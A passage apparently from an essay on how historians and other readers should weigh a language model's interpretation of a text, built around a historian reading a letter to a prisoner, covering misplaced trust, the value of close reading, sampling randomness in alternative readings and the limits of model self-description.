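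If she copies the answer into her book without asking anyone, she has only what Weber called a plausible hypothesis, written in unusually confident prose. Razeghi calls this "interpretive misplacement", which means taking a model's reading for the settled meaning without stating which sources and standards it relies on, which other readings are defensible, and which passages support it. For example, a lawyer who relies on a model's summary of a case may never learn that one of the judges dissented.

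A reader may also lose something by not working out an interpretation herself. Grimwood (2025) reports Culbertson's argument that close reading produces an understanding with a value of its own, which programs that quickly extract information don't provide. Students who write better about a poem after seeing a model's interpretation may have understood the poem better or only borrowed the model's ideas. Teachers can partly test this by having them write about a second poem without help.

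The fifth condition is that interpreters who examine their own standpoint can dispute the account. The model's answer is easier to dispute than the vectors that distant readers use, because it consists of sentences about a letter that anyone can read. The historian can point to a line that doesn't fit, or ask for the best case for another reading, such as that the man is boasting. Razeghi recommends that systems set out such alternatives side by side, with the assumptions behind each.

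But when a model produces several readings of a text, they may differ only because the next word is chosen partly at random. A disagreement between two historians who know the evidence is different, because it suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the question or that the historians bring different expectations to it.

Examining standpoints is harder still. A colleague who finds only bravado in the letter can ask herself whether she would have read it that way if she had grown up on that street. The model will describe a standpoint if the historian asks, but its accounts of itself are unreliable, so she can learn more by trying a model trained on different texts. She also has to ask why the model's answer convinced her so quickly. Perhaps most of what she knows about letters to prisoners comes from films, and much of what the model learned about them comes from the same films or from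 people who had seen them.

After her book is published, a neighbour may tell her that the brothers had used "regards" to mean stones since they were boys. She will have to answer him herself, and she can do that only if she knows which lines of the letter and which conversations on the street her reading relied on.
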